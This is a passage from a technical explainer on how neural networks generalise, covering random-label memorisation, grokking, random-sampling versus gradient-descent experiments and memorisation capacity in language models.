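| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

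These results rule out capacity as the explanation for good test scores. Any guaranteed limit on the gap between training and test accuracy that depends only on the network, the training procedure and the number of examples must be the same for true and random labels, because none of those changed. With random labels, the small Inception network's gap was about 90 percentage points, so the limit must be at least that high. A limit that high is useless for the run with true labels, where the gap was 14 points.

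Training left almost none of the random labels wrong. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that it would have left many wrong if gradient descent reached only a small, simple part of what the network can express, as a defender of capacity might argue. Explicit regularisation doesn't explain the network's generalisation either. Randomly cropping the images and adding *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared norm of the weights, raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. But regularisation can sometimes limit memorising, as AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels.

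The networks stored 50,000 arbitrary answers when there was no rule to learn, but they may do something quite different when there is one, so this doesn't show that networks memorise real data. Even with random labels, networks can learn more than the labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh photographs sometimes did better than networks that skipped the first stage, and sometimes worse, so they had evidently learned something about the photographs themselves.

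### Patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared how networks learn real data and noise. If a network stored each example separately, all examples should be about equally hard to learn. They trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starts. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, as one would expect if some examples follow simple patterns and others don't. When random noise replaced the images, the examples differed in difficulty no more than chance would predict. Adding more examples also lengthened training much more for noise than for real data.

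The most direct evidence came from Arpit and colleagues, who gave between 20% and 80% of the training examples random labels and tracked accuracy on held-out images. That accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. During this decline, the networks were learning a more intricate function, as shown by a large rise in the share of images whose predicted class flipped after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice.

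The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains this order by noting that examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while the pushes from randomly labelled examples mostly cancel. In the linear model with one strong feature, 10,000 weak ones and ten wrong labels in 100, 90 examples push the strong feature's weight one way at the first step and ten push it the other way, a net push of 80. The pattern of weak features that identifies a single example gets a push from that example alone. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the step size is 0.001, the strong feature's weight is within 1% of its final value after 50 steps, but the model starts to reproduce the wrong labels only after roughly 600. For most of the steps in between, it gives the correct answer even for the mislabelled examples.

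Much longer runs show the same order. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. For the first 100 to 300 epochs (passes through the training data), the networks learned only the correctly labelled images. The largest network then fitted the wrong labels and went through double descent, with its test loss falling again after about 7,000 epochs. The two smaller networks fitted both kinds of label equally well by the end, but their test loss never recovered in this way.

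A network that learns patterns first can still learn the wrong ones. The wrong labels in these experiments were random, but if someone had labelled every frog on a leaf as a bird, the errors would have formed a consistent pattern that a network could learn early. Arpit and colleagues could use dropout to slow memorising with little loss of accuracy on real data, but they left the main puzzle open. They said it was unclear why networks that can fit noise find solutions that generalise.

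### Networks trained to give wrong answers

Correctly labelled training data might have no bad solutions that gradient descent can easily find. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by adding a term to the loss. The usual term rewarded right answers on the training set, and the added term rewarded wrong answers on extra examples from the same source.

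Huang and colleagues' best-known result comes from a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in a "swiss roll". Ordinary SGD reached perfect training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy. They then started the altered training from many points along SGD's path. Each time they found nearby weights with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gets 50%. They illustrated the closeness with a two-dimensional map of weight space, which does not preserve distances exactly.

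A repeat of the test used photographs of house numbers, with 531,000 extra images available for the second term. Two ResNet-18 networks with the same starting weights and settings both reached 100% training accuracy, but the one trained normally scored 97.1% on the test images and the other scored 28.2%. So there are solutions that fit a real training set perfectly and generalise badly, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

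Huang and colleagues think the shape of the loss explains why networks generalise better than the choice of optimiser does. They trained one kind of network on CIFAR-10 with 13 different methods, two of which did not use gradients. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model with about 300,000 weights, which fitted the training images perfectly but got only 49% of the test images right. They also measured the region of low training loss around each solution. For networks trained on images of house numbers, the regions around good solutions had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those around bad ones. A slight difference in width can produce such a ratio, because in a network with 270,000 weights, a region that is 10% wider in every direction has about 10^11,000 times the volume.

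These volumes are for individual regions, so they don't show which kind of solution takes up more of weight space in total. Bad regions could each be much smaller but more numerous, and the counting argument was about their number. The bad networks also had to fit a large set of extra wrong answers, which alone could shrink their regions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports noticeably smaller regions for bad networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 even when the extra mislabelled examples made up only about 3% of the training set. This reduces the concern about extra wrong answers but doesn't remove it, because those networks still had to memorise some.

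Huang and colleagues also built a problem that ordinary training gets wrong. When a wide gap separated a ring of red points from a ring of blue ones, networks learned a circular boundary. When the gap was very narrow, they picked out red points piecemeal, although a circle would still have separated the classes perfectly. A circle in such a narrow gap misclassifies points after a tiny change to the weights, so few nearby weight settings fit the data.

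### Generalising long after memorising

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found networks that memorised first and generalised much later. They used tables of arithmetic modulo a prime number, such as 97. They trained a small transformer with about 400,000 weights on half the entries of a division table and tested it on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about which numbers were close together, or even that the symbols stood for numbers.

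Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the half of the table held out from training stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. Anyone who stopped this run after 10,000 steps would have concluded that training had selected a network that only memorises. Power and colleagues called the delayed improvement *grokking*.

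The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On a related task about combining permutations, when the training set contained 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of the table raised the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, generalising with five points less data takes five to eight times as long. With weight decay, networks needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to training, though the million-step run did not use weight decay. On some tables, the networks did not generalise. For x³ + xy² + y, they memorised the training entries but failed on the rest even when trained on 95% of the table, at least within the 100,000 steps allowed. As with parity, the target was hard to learn even though it has a short description.

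### A clock inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one such network adds numbers modulo 113. The network was a one-layer transformer trained with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible additions.

The network places each number on a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours. To add 100 and 50 on this clock, one moves 100 steps and then 50 more, which makes one full turn and 37 steps, so the answer is 37. The network combines the two rotations using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to

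cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is correct. With k = 1, the correct answer 37 would score 1 and the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, which is hardly a difference. The network uses five clocks, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If the five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by editing the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. They then tracked the clock mechanism during training. The network memorised for the first 1,400 epochs. Over the next 8,000, the clock mechanism grew steadily while the test loss barely moved. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorising parts and the test loss suddenly dropped. The jump in test accuracy therefore came at the end of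 a gradual change that had not been visible in the training or test scores.

The measurements require knowing the finished mechanism, so they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come. They also describe small networks on very simple tasks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the architecture or training settings leads to different mechanisms even for modular addition.

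### Weight decay and the cheaper solution

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why a network would abandon a solution that already fits its training data. A *circuit* is a part of the network that carries out one computation. Once all the training answers are right, higher scores for those answers still lower the loss, but they usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces a given score with smaller weights. If the generalising circuit does this but takes longer to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

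Which circuit needs the smaller squared norm depends on the number of training examples. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a general rule covers new examples without a larger norm. For illustration, suppose the rule needs a squared norm of 100 to give the right answers a certain score, and memorising needs 0.05 per example. Memorising then needs less than the rule with 1,000 examples (50) and more with 4,000 (200). The two need the same squared norm at 2,000 examples, the *critical dataset size*.

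Varma and colleagues derived predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113:

- Memorising should need more weight as the dataset grows, and the general rule should not. They confirmed this by comparing networks trained on random labels with networks that used almost only the clock mechanism.
- A network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples. It did, and test accuracy dropped from near perfect to near zero as the smaller dataset fell below a threshold. They called this *ungrokking*.
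- The threshold should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because a stronger penalty raises both costs in proportion. It didn't.
- Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and partial test accuracy. The theory allowed this without requiring it. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it, including one that reached 83%.

Ungrokking is the most informative of these results about what training selects. Gradient descent moved a network away from a general rule that was right on every training example, because memorising had become more efficient. Grokking is therefore not only a matter of waiting long enough, since a network that had found the general rule would then have kept it.

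Later work supports parts of this account. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that, after a network memorises its training set, training with weight decay approximately minimises the weight norm among settings with zero training loss. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained on modular addition grokked under most of the learning rules tested, but under sign descent and three others they fitted the training set and stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. The networks that failed had kept more weight in directions that don't affect the training answers. Weight decay normally removes this weight.

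### Grokking without weight decay

The million-step run had no weight decay, and Varma and colleagues acknowledged that such cases make their explanation incomplete. They suggested that the implicit bias of gradient descent may have a similar but weaker effect. This is plausible because the maximum-margin theorems describe a tendency towards larger scores for a given norm, which can take effect extremely slowly in linear classifiers.

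Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a reason why networks often fail to grok without regularisation. As with linear classifiers, a network that gets every training answer right can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its scores. If two candidate answers score 2 and 0, the loss is 0.127, and doubling the scores reduces it to 0.018. They found that this rescaling dominates training after memorisation and delays any useful change. The loss calculation also adds up exponentials of the scores, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds away a wrong answer's term once its score is about 17 below the correct one's. When all the wrong answers' terms disappear, the calculated loss is exactly zero and learning stops.

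They tested both parts of the explanation by changing the training. Replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly let networks grok without regularisation. Removing the part of each step that only rescales the scores let networks generalise without a long period of memorising first. Giving each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own input also removed the delay, because the codes made memorising harder. The delay therefore comes partly from how researchers set up the task.

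In the runs without regularisation, the weights grew while the networks learned to generalise. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report the same result in *When Data Falls Short* and conclude that weight decay and shrinking weights are not the primary explanation. These results refute the idea that weights must shrink before a network can generalise. They are weaker evidence against Varma's account, which concerns the weight needed per unit of score, because scores and weights can grow together while the network shifts to the circuit that needs less weight per unit.

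Singh and colleagues also got networks to generalise below the data threshold. With 20% of the table for addition modulo 107, networks trained only on the correct answers failed even after 30,000 steps, but networks succeeded when they were trained to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already learned addition modulo 113. Those probabilities contain information that the correct answers alone lack, so the critical size depends on the information in each example as well as on the number of examples.

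*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that removing weight decay after a network had grokked a bracket-matching task lowered its accuracy by only 0.009. The paper concludes that weight decay compresses the solution and does not drive generalisation. Because the experiment removed weight decay only after the network had generalised, it supports the claim about compression better than the claim about generalisation.

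### How general the delay is

Other explanations concern *features*, the internal quantities from which a network's last layer computes its answer. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found that the features improve slowly throughout training, while the last layer quickly fits the training examples. A popular account holds instead that a network first fits its training data with roughly the features it started with and learns better ones only later. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had produced grokking on images, language and molecules. Chou and colleagues re-examined the case of handwritten digits and attribute the delay in generalising to an unusual training set-up that first made the features worse.

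"Grokking" may refer to several different processes. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network that improves late and abruptly on test data even though it cannot memorise its training sample. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews the rival accounts and finds no unified explanation yet. Researchers agree more that gradient descent can settle on a memorising network first, and that whether it stays there depends on the amount of data, the regularisation and the length of training.

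Networks with ample capacity to memorise their training data don't always memorise it first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. They estimated each network's capacity from the amount of random data it could store, and measured how long it took to memorise random labels and how long it took to generalise on division. Some networks had more than enough capacity to memorise the training set but generalised without any delay, because generalising was faster. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising.

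Larger networks memorise faster. Song and Ye's fitted formula predicts that memorising random labels takes about 3,100 epochs when the labels take up half of a network's capacity and 37 epochs when they take up a tenth. They extrapolated their formulas to predict that for primes above about 168, no network of any size would consistently grok, meaning generalise only some time after memorising. For the primes 197 and 199, no size they tried showed this delay in all ten runs. So with enough data, even the larger networks did not reliably memorise before generalising.

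Varma and colleagues doubt that such sharp transitions are typical of realistic tasks. Modular arithmetic has one general rule that is efficient but slow to learn and one way of memorising that is inefficient but fast to learn, with nothing in between. A language model has to learn many things, including spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and each probably involves circuits that differ in efficiency and learning speed. The model can then memorise and generalise at the same time, so a single test score may hide both.

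## Experiments that replace gradient descent with random sampling

The grokking experiments varied the details of training, but nearly all of them used gradient descent. Other researchers have instead drawn weight settings at random, kept the ones that fit the training data, and tested those on new data. If these networks do as well as trained ones, the architecture alone is enough to produce good generalisation, but if they do worse, the optimiser matters too.

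Suppose a task has two equally common classes. Guessing gets 50% of new examples right, random networks that fit the training data get 80%, and trained networks get 95%. The architecture then accounts for the first 30 points above guessing and the optimiser for the other 15.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines the idea behind these experiments, the *volume hypothesis*. It holds that when weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the settings that fit the training data and generalise well have a much larger total probability than those that fit it and don't. If this is true, guess and check (drawing settings until one fits) will usually find a network that generalises well. But gradient descent doesn't draw settings at random, so the hypothesis explains the success of trained networks only if gradient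 descent reaches each function about as often as guess and check would.

### How often each method finds the same function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network a million times on the same 10,000 handwritten digits, starting from new random weights each time. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and had to tell even digits from odd ones. Each run stopped once the network got every training image right. Mingard and colleagues then recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated each pattern of answers as one function. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible patterns.

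Mingard and colleagues also needed the probability that random weights would produce each pattern, given that those weights fit the training images. Guess and check could never fit 10,000 images, so they used a Gaussian process, which exactly describes only infinitely wide networks. A million random draws from it had an average test error of 1.61%, compared with 1.88% for SGD. Both methods produced 913 of the same patterns, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. For the most common patterns, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. They found similar agreement for several variants of SGD, for pictures of clothing and for film reviews. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias and the optimiser a secondary one.

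Two accurate methods will inevitably agree to some extent. Only 5,051 of the 10^30 patterns contain two errors or fewer, so methods that make about two errors per 100 images will often produce the same pattern. Mistakes on different images were also roughly independent, so the probabilities match mostly because both methods misclassify the same images about equally often. But accuracy alone doesn't guarantee such a close match. Mingard and colleagues also tried the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its average error was 1.69%, yet it never produced the functions found in about a third of the SGD runs.

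The Gaussian process is a bigger concern, because real networks have finite width. In the main comparison it also gave more weight to functions whose outputs on the training images were close to fixed target values. That is stricter than requiring the right label for every image, and it could make the random draws look better than draws from guess and check would.

### Guessing until the data fit

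In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) first showed that bad solutions exist for a toy problem by altering the loss so that small networks fit 11 training points but failed on five test points. They then used guess and check instead of gradient descent on real images, to test whether gradient descent is the reason ordinary training avoids such solutions.

They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to tell apart two classes of digits or photographs from between 2 and 32 training images. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the settings that got every training image right. The network could have fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, but the settings they found by guessing did about as well as those found by SGD.

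This result depended on how Chiang and colleagues compared the networks. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network can lower the loss without changing any answer, so they divided out the size of the weights before calculating the loss, and compared guessed and trained networks with the same normalised loss. They acknowledged that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks had a higher normalised loss. A low normalised loss roughly corresponds to a wide margin, and the theorems about classification suggest that gradient descent tends to widen margins. Matching on the loss may therefore remove part of what gradient descent contributes.

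For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that need no gradients, such as changing one weight at a time. The networks found this way also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But a step-by-step search is not a random draw, and Chiang and colleagues did not count this result as direct support for the volume hypothesis.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the guess-and-check result to the way networks map weights to functions. The result held under a different loss function but disappeared with an "unbiased learner", an architecture without the usual preference for simple functions.

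### A better start for gradient descent

Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and traced the apparent tie to the starting weights. They used each method to collect 2,000 LeNet networks that correctly labelled the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed.

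Large starting weights produce large scores, which can stop learning early. If the correct class leads by 2, the gradient that increases the lead has a size of about 0.12. If all the scores are ten times larger, the lead is 20 and the gradient is about 0.000000002. SGD then practically stops as soon as it classifies the training images correctly, while some of them are still close to the boundary between the classes. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because scaling a layer of these networks doesn't change which class has the highest score.

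Peleg and Hein also objected to the way Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss across networks of different widths. The normalisation divides by each layer's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A layer that passes on 25 numbers unchanged has a norm of 5, and one that passes on 100 numbers unchanged has a norm of 10, although neither stretches its input. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest rate at which the output changed with the input. At a fixed loss, guessed networks improved with width under the first normalisation and got worse under the second.

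Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks always did worse with guess and check, and with SGD they never did better and sometimes did worse, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. Peleg and Hein do not conclude that depth is harmful in general, since they used at most 32 training images and deep networks are known to do well with more data.

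They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already labelled every training image correctly, but SGD improved nearly all of them on new images. This is strong evidence that the optimiser matters, at least with so few training examples.

The 82.8% accuracy of guess and check matters just as much for the dispute about counting arguments. A function drawn uniformly from those that fit the 16 images would get about half of the new images right. Drawing weights instead of functions raises that to about 83% without gradient descent. SGD raises it further, to about 96%.

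### Measuring volume with methods from physics

Guess and check soon becomes impractical as the training set grows. If each guess had a 50% chance of getting each label right, fitting 32 images would take about four billion guesses, and fitting 42 would take about four trillion.

Physicists face a similar problem when estimating how many arrangements of a material's atoms have a given energy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, applied the physicists' methods to networks by treating each weight as an atom's position and the training loss as the energy. They estimated the *entropy*, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a particular training loss and test accuracy. A setting drawn at random from those with a given training loss will almost certainly have a test accuracy near the one with the highest entropy. *Correlation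 between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had already applied this approach to a small network that learned to separate two spirals, and found that the settings with the highest entropy had very high test accuracy.

Yang and colleagues compared these typical settings with those SGD found at the same training loss. The typical settings generally did better on two spirals with 40 training points, on house prices and on handwritten digits. For the digits, a network with 362 weights learned from 250 images, and the advantage was clearest at low training loss. For a model that predicted a property of polymers from their chemical formulas, they did slightly better or about the same. The advantage shrank as networks became wider, and in one spiral task it vanished at 1,000 units per layer.

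*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an even larger advantage for random sampling in networks that grok. It compares a network that memorises first to a liquid that cools too fast and gets stuck as a glass. An optimiser based on the sampling method removed the delay before generalisation. Gradient descent can therefore generalise worse than a random draw for part of training, even if it reaches a good solution later.

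### The Wang–Landau method

Peleg and Hein found that SGD beats random sampling, while Yang and colleagues usually found the reverse. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference. They tested this with the Wang–Landau method on networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Yang and colleagues had used modified forms of the same method.

The smallest of these networks had 75,958 weights and so 2^75,958 possible settings, a number with more than 22,000 digits. The aim is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of these settings that have training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Each combination of A and Q is called a cell.

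Suppose one cell contains 1,000 settings and another contains one. A walk that changes weights at random would spend 1,000 times as long in the first cell, and with realistic numbers it would never find the second. If g were known, the walk could correct for this by accepting a move with probability

min(1, g(current cell) / g(proposed cell)).

It would then always accept a move into the small cell, but would accept a move into the large one only once in 1,000 tries, and would spend equal time in both. Since g is unknown, the method estimates it during the walk:

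1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every cell, and choose a factor f of about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new training and test accuracies.
3. Accept or reject the change by the rule above, using the current estimates of g.
4. Multiply the estimate for the cell where the walk now is by f, and add one to that cell's count of visits.
5. When all cells have had a similar number of visits, replace f with its square root, reset the counts and continue.

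Frequently visited cells get higher estimates, which makes the walk less likely to enter them again. Early on, the estimates change quickly and are rough. Each reduction of f makes the changes smaller. Pakman and colleagues stopped after about 17 reductions, when f was below 1.00001. At that point, the ratio of two cells' estimates approximates the ratio of the numbers of settings they contain.

To save time, they divided the range of accuracies into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighbouring walks swap settings. They also restricted the estimate to settings with at most five training errors and to a band of test accuracies around the peak. With 300 or 600 training images, a single estimate still took 11 to 27 days.

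### How the gap changes with more data

Pakman and colleagues ran the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Both have ten classes, so guessing gets 10% right. Randomly sampling settings that fit the training data perfectly would almost always give the test accuracy that the largest number of them share. The table compares this accuracy with that of full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, for the smallest network.

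| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Lead (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

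Gradient descent's lead in percentage points fell as the training set grew. The same happened with a wider network on both datasets. With a deeper network, the lead fell steadily on Fashion-MNIST, but on MNIST it fell from 25.7 to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They also found that the test accuracies of the settings that fit the training data clustered more tightly around the peak as the training set grew.

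The last column, the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent, complicates this conclusion. The ratio falls on Fashion-MNIST but rises from 1.7 to 2.2 on MNIST. With 600 digits, a randomly drawn network makes more than twice as many mistakes as a trained one. Gradient descent's lead in accuracy on MNIST may shrink partly because both methods have less room to improve as they approach 100%.

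The size of the lead also depends on the form of gradient descent. SGD with small batches did worse than full-batch training on MNIST, so its lead with 600 images and the smallest network was only 6.7 points. Both versions used Adam to adjust the steps, and Adam has an implicit bias of its own.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation for the earlier disagreement, because Yang and colleagues found an advantage for random sampling with 250 digits, while Pakman and colleagues found a clear advantage for gradient descent with 300. The networks also differed. One had 362 adjustable weights and the other had about 76,000 binary weights, and Yang's results suggest that sampling does better in narrow networks. Yang and colleagues compared networks at the same low training loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues required only that the sampled networks label every training image correctly. But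 loss doesn't fully explain the disagreement either. When Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after one pass through the data, its normalised losses were similar to those of guessed networks, and SGD still did better at equal loss.

Binary weights may put random sampling at a disadvantage. They can't be close to zero, so they can't switch neurons off, and switched-off neurons are a large source of redundancy in ordinary networks. Pakman and colleagues say that their networks differ from typical ones and that they do not aim to model large-scale training directly. Their largest training set had only 600 images, while MNIST contains tens of thousands. If the lead continues to shrink, it might become negligible on the full set, but the measurements are also compatible with it levelling off.

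### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues proved that random sampling, or guess and check, can be much worse than gradient descent at filling in a table by matrix factorisation. As the matrices become wider, guess and check eventually does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. The proof covers linear networks and some nonlinear ones, but not ReLU networks. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent can generalise well on such problems, so the optimiser is necessary for good generalisation here.

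The two-by-two table with 1 and 2 in the top row, and 2 and a missing entry in the bottom row, shows why. Each entry of the product is a sum with one term for each unit of width. When the width is very large and the weights are random, the four entries behave like independent random numbers. Knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth, which is as likely to be negative as positive.

Depth has the opposite effect. A single pattern usually dominates the product of many random matrices, so the product is close to rank one and the missing entry must be close to 4. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as depth increases, for linear networks with weights rescaled to keep the product at a fixed size. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth they tried.

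This test is harder than image recognition in one respect, because Alexander and colleagues measure generalisation only on inputs at right angles to all the training inputs, whereas a new photograph usually resembles some of the training photographs. That may be why extra width was so damaging here but did not harm the randomly sampled image classifiers. Peleg and Hein found that width had no effect on guess and check, and Pakman and colleagues found a small improvement in most cases. For ReLU networks, Madhow and Wang's bound for random interpolating networks gets weaker as width increases, but enough data can compensate.

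The effect of depth is just as unsettled. Depth helps guess and check in matrix factorisation, but it hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments and had mixed effects in Pakman and colleagues' experiments. There may be no general answer to whether neural networks need gradient descent, since it can depend on the network's shape and the task.

### Whether volume explains anything

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose studied the chance of drawing a particular trained network. Pakman and colleagues point out that this measures the size of individual regions with low training error, while the volume hypothesis is about the total size of all the fitting regions that generalise. Suppose there is one good region, 1,000 times as large as each of a million bad regions. A particular good network would then look far more probable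 than a particular bad one, but 99.9% of random draws that fit the data would be bad.

Pakman and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. Saying that networks generalise because good solutions fill most of the volume comes close to restating what needs explaining. They write that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundational explanation, because whether a solution is good depends on data outside the training set. Suppose two tasks have the same training labels but opposite labels on every new input. The same weight settings fit the training labels in both tasks, and they fill the same volume. If 95% of that volume does well on one task, it does badly on the other.

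Their preferred explanation is the network's bias towards simple functions, which researchers can measure without knowing the right answers. On this view, the volume hypothesis follows from two facts. The network has this bias, and the task's true function is simple for that network, so good solutions have a large volume. The sampling experiments are still useful because they show how much accuracy these two facts can produce without gradient descent. With 600 handwritten digits and binary weights, random sampling raised accuracy from 10% to 75%, and gradient descent raised it to 88.5%.

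## Memorisation and overfitting in large language models

A small transformer that learns modular arithmetic goes through the same few thousand examples thousands of times, until it gets every one right. A large language model, by contrast, learns during *pretraining*, the main stage of training, to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. It rarely goes through that text more than once, as Baron, Berman and colleagues note in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026).

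A model trained in a single pass over its data has little chance to overfit in the classical sense. The loss on each new batch is measured before the weights are updated on it, so it reflects performance on unseen text, and training loss stays close to test loss unless the data contains duplicates. The loss also stays well above zero, because the continuation of a sentence can't be predicted with certainty. The model still needs an inductive bias, however much text is available, because most new sentences differ from every earlier one.

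### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, began by measuring how much models store from data with no pattern to learn. They trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence 704. If a trained model gives a sequence a probability of 2^−100, a standard coding method can use the model to encode the sequence in 100 bits, so the model must store the other 604.

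As the number of sequences grew, the total amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to the content of about 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

Memorisation is harder to measure in real text, because a model can often predict a sentence it has not stored. For example, it may correctly complete a training text that gives the value of 2^100 by doing the arithmetic. Morris and colleagues therefore use a *reference model*, usually a larger one trained on much more text, and count how many fewer bits the trained model needs to encode the same text. If a passage takes 100 bits with the reference model and 30 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 70 bits. The result depends on the reference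 model, since any general knowledge that only the trained model has counts as memorisation.

With small collections of text, models filled their capacity. Once the collection contained more information than a model could hold, memorisation of individual samples fell and predictions of new text improved. Morris and colleagues call this grokking, although they varied the amount of data rather than the length of training. Test loss rose as the information in the data approached the model's capacity and fell quickly beyond that point, another case of double descent. One explanation they offer is that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to store what they have in common.

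If much larger models have the same capacity per weight, one with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens can store only about 0.002 bits per token. Morris and colleagues also fitted a formula for how well someone can tell from the loss whether a model was trained on a text. It predicts that for models trained on at least 100 tokens per weight, such guesses will be no better than chance on the average text, so these models should have almost no gap between training and test loss.

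Other experiments give different capacities. Song and Ye measured about 0.8 bits per weight in small transformers. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026). Basareh and colleagues think short training and poor tuning made earlier estimates too low. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, and the width needed to learn them all grew only logarithmically with their number. But the total number of weights cannot grow that slowly, because the weights have to store the information in each random fact. In these experiments, the vocabulary grew with the number of facts, and each added word had its own weights.

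### Passages that models can reproduce

A model that memorises very little of each text on average can still memorise some texts in full. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and a model with no memory of it would need 3 bits to encode each one. Storing the novel exactly would then take 300,000 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of the capacity of a model with 8 billion weights.

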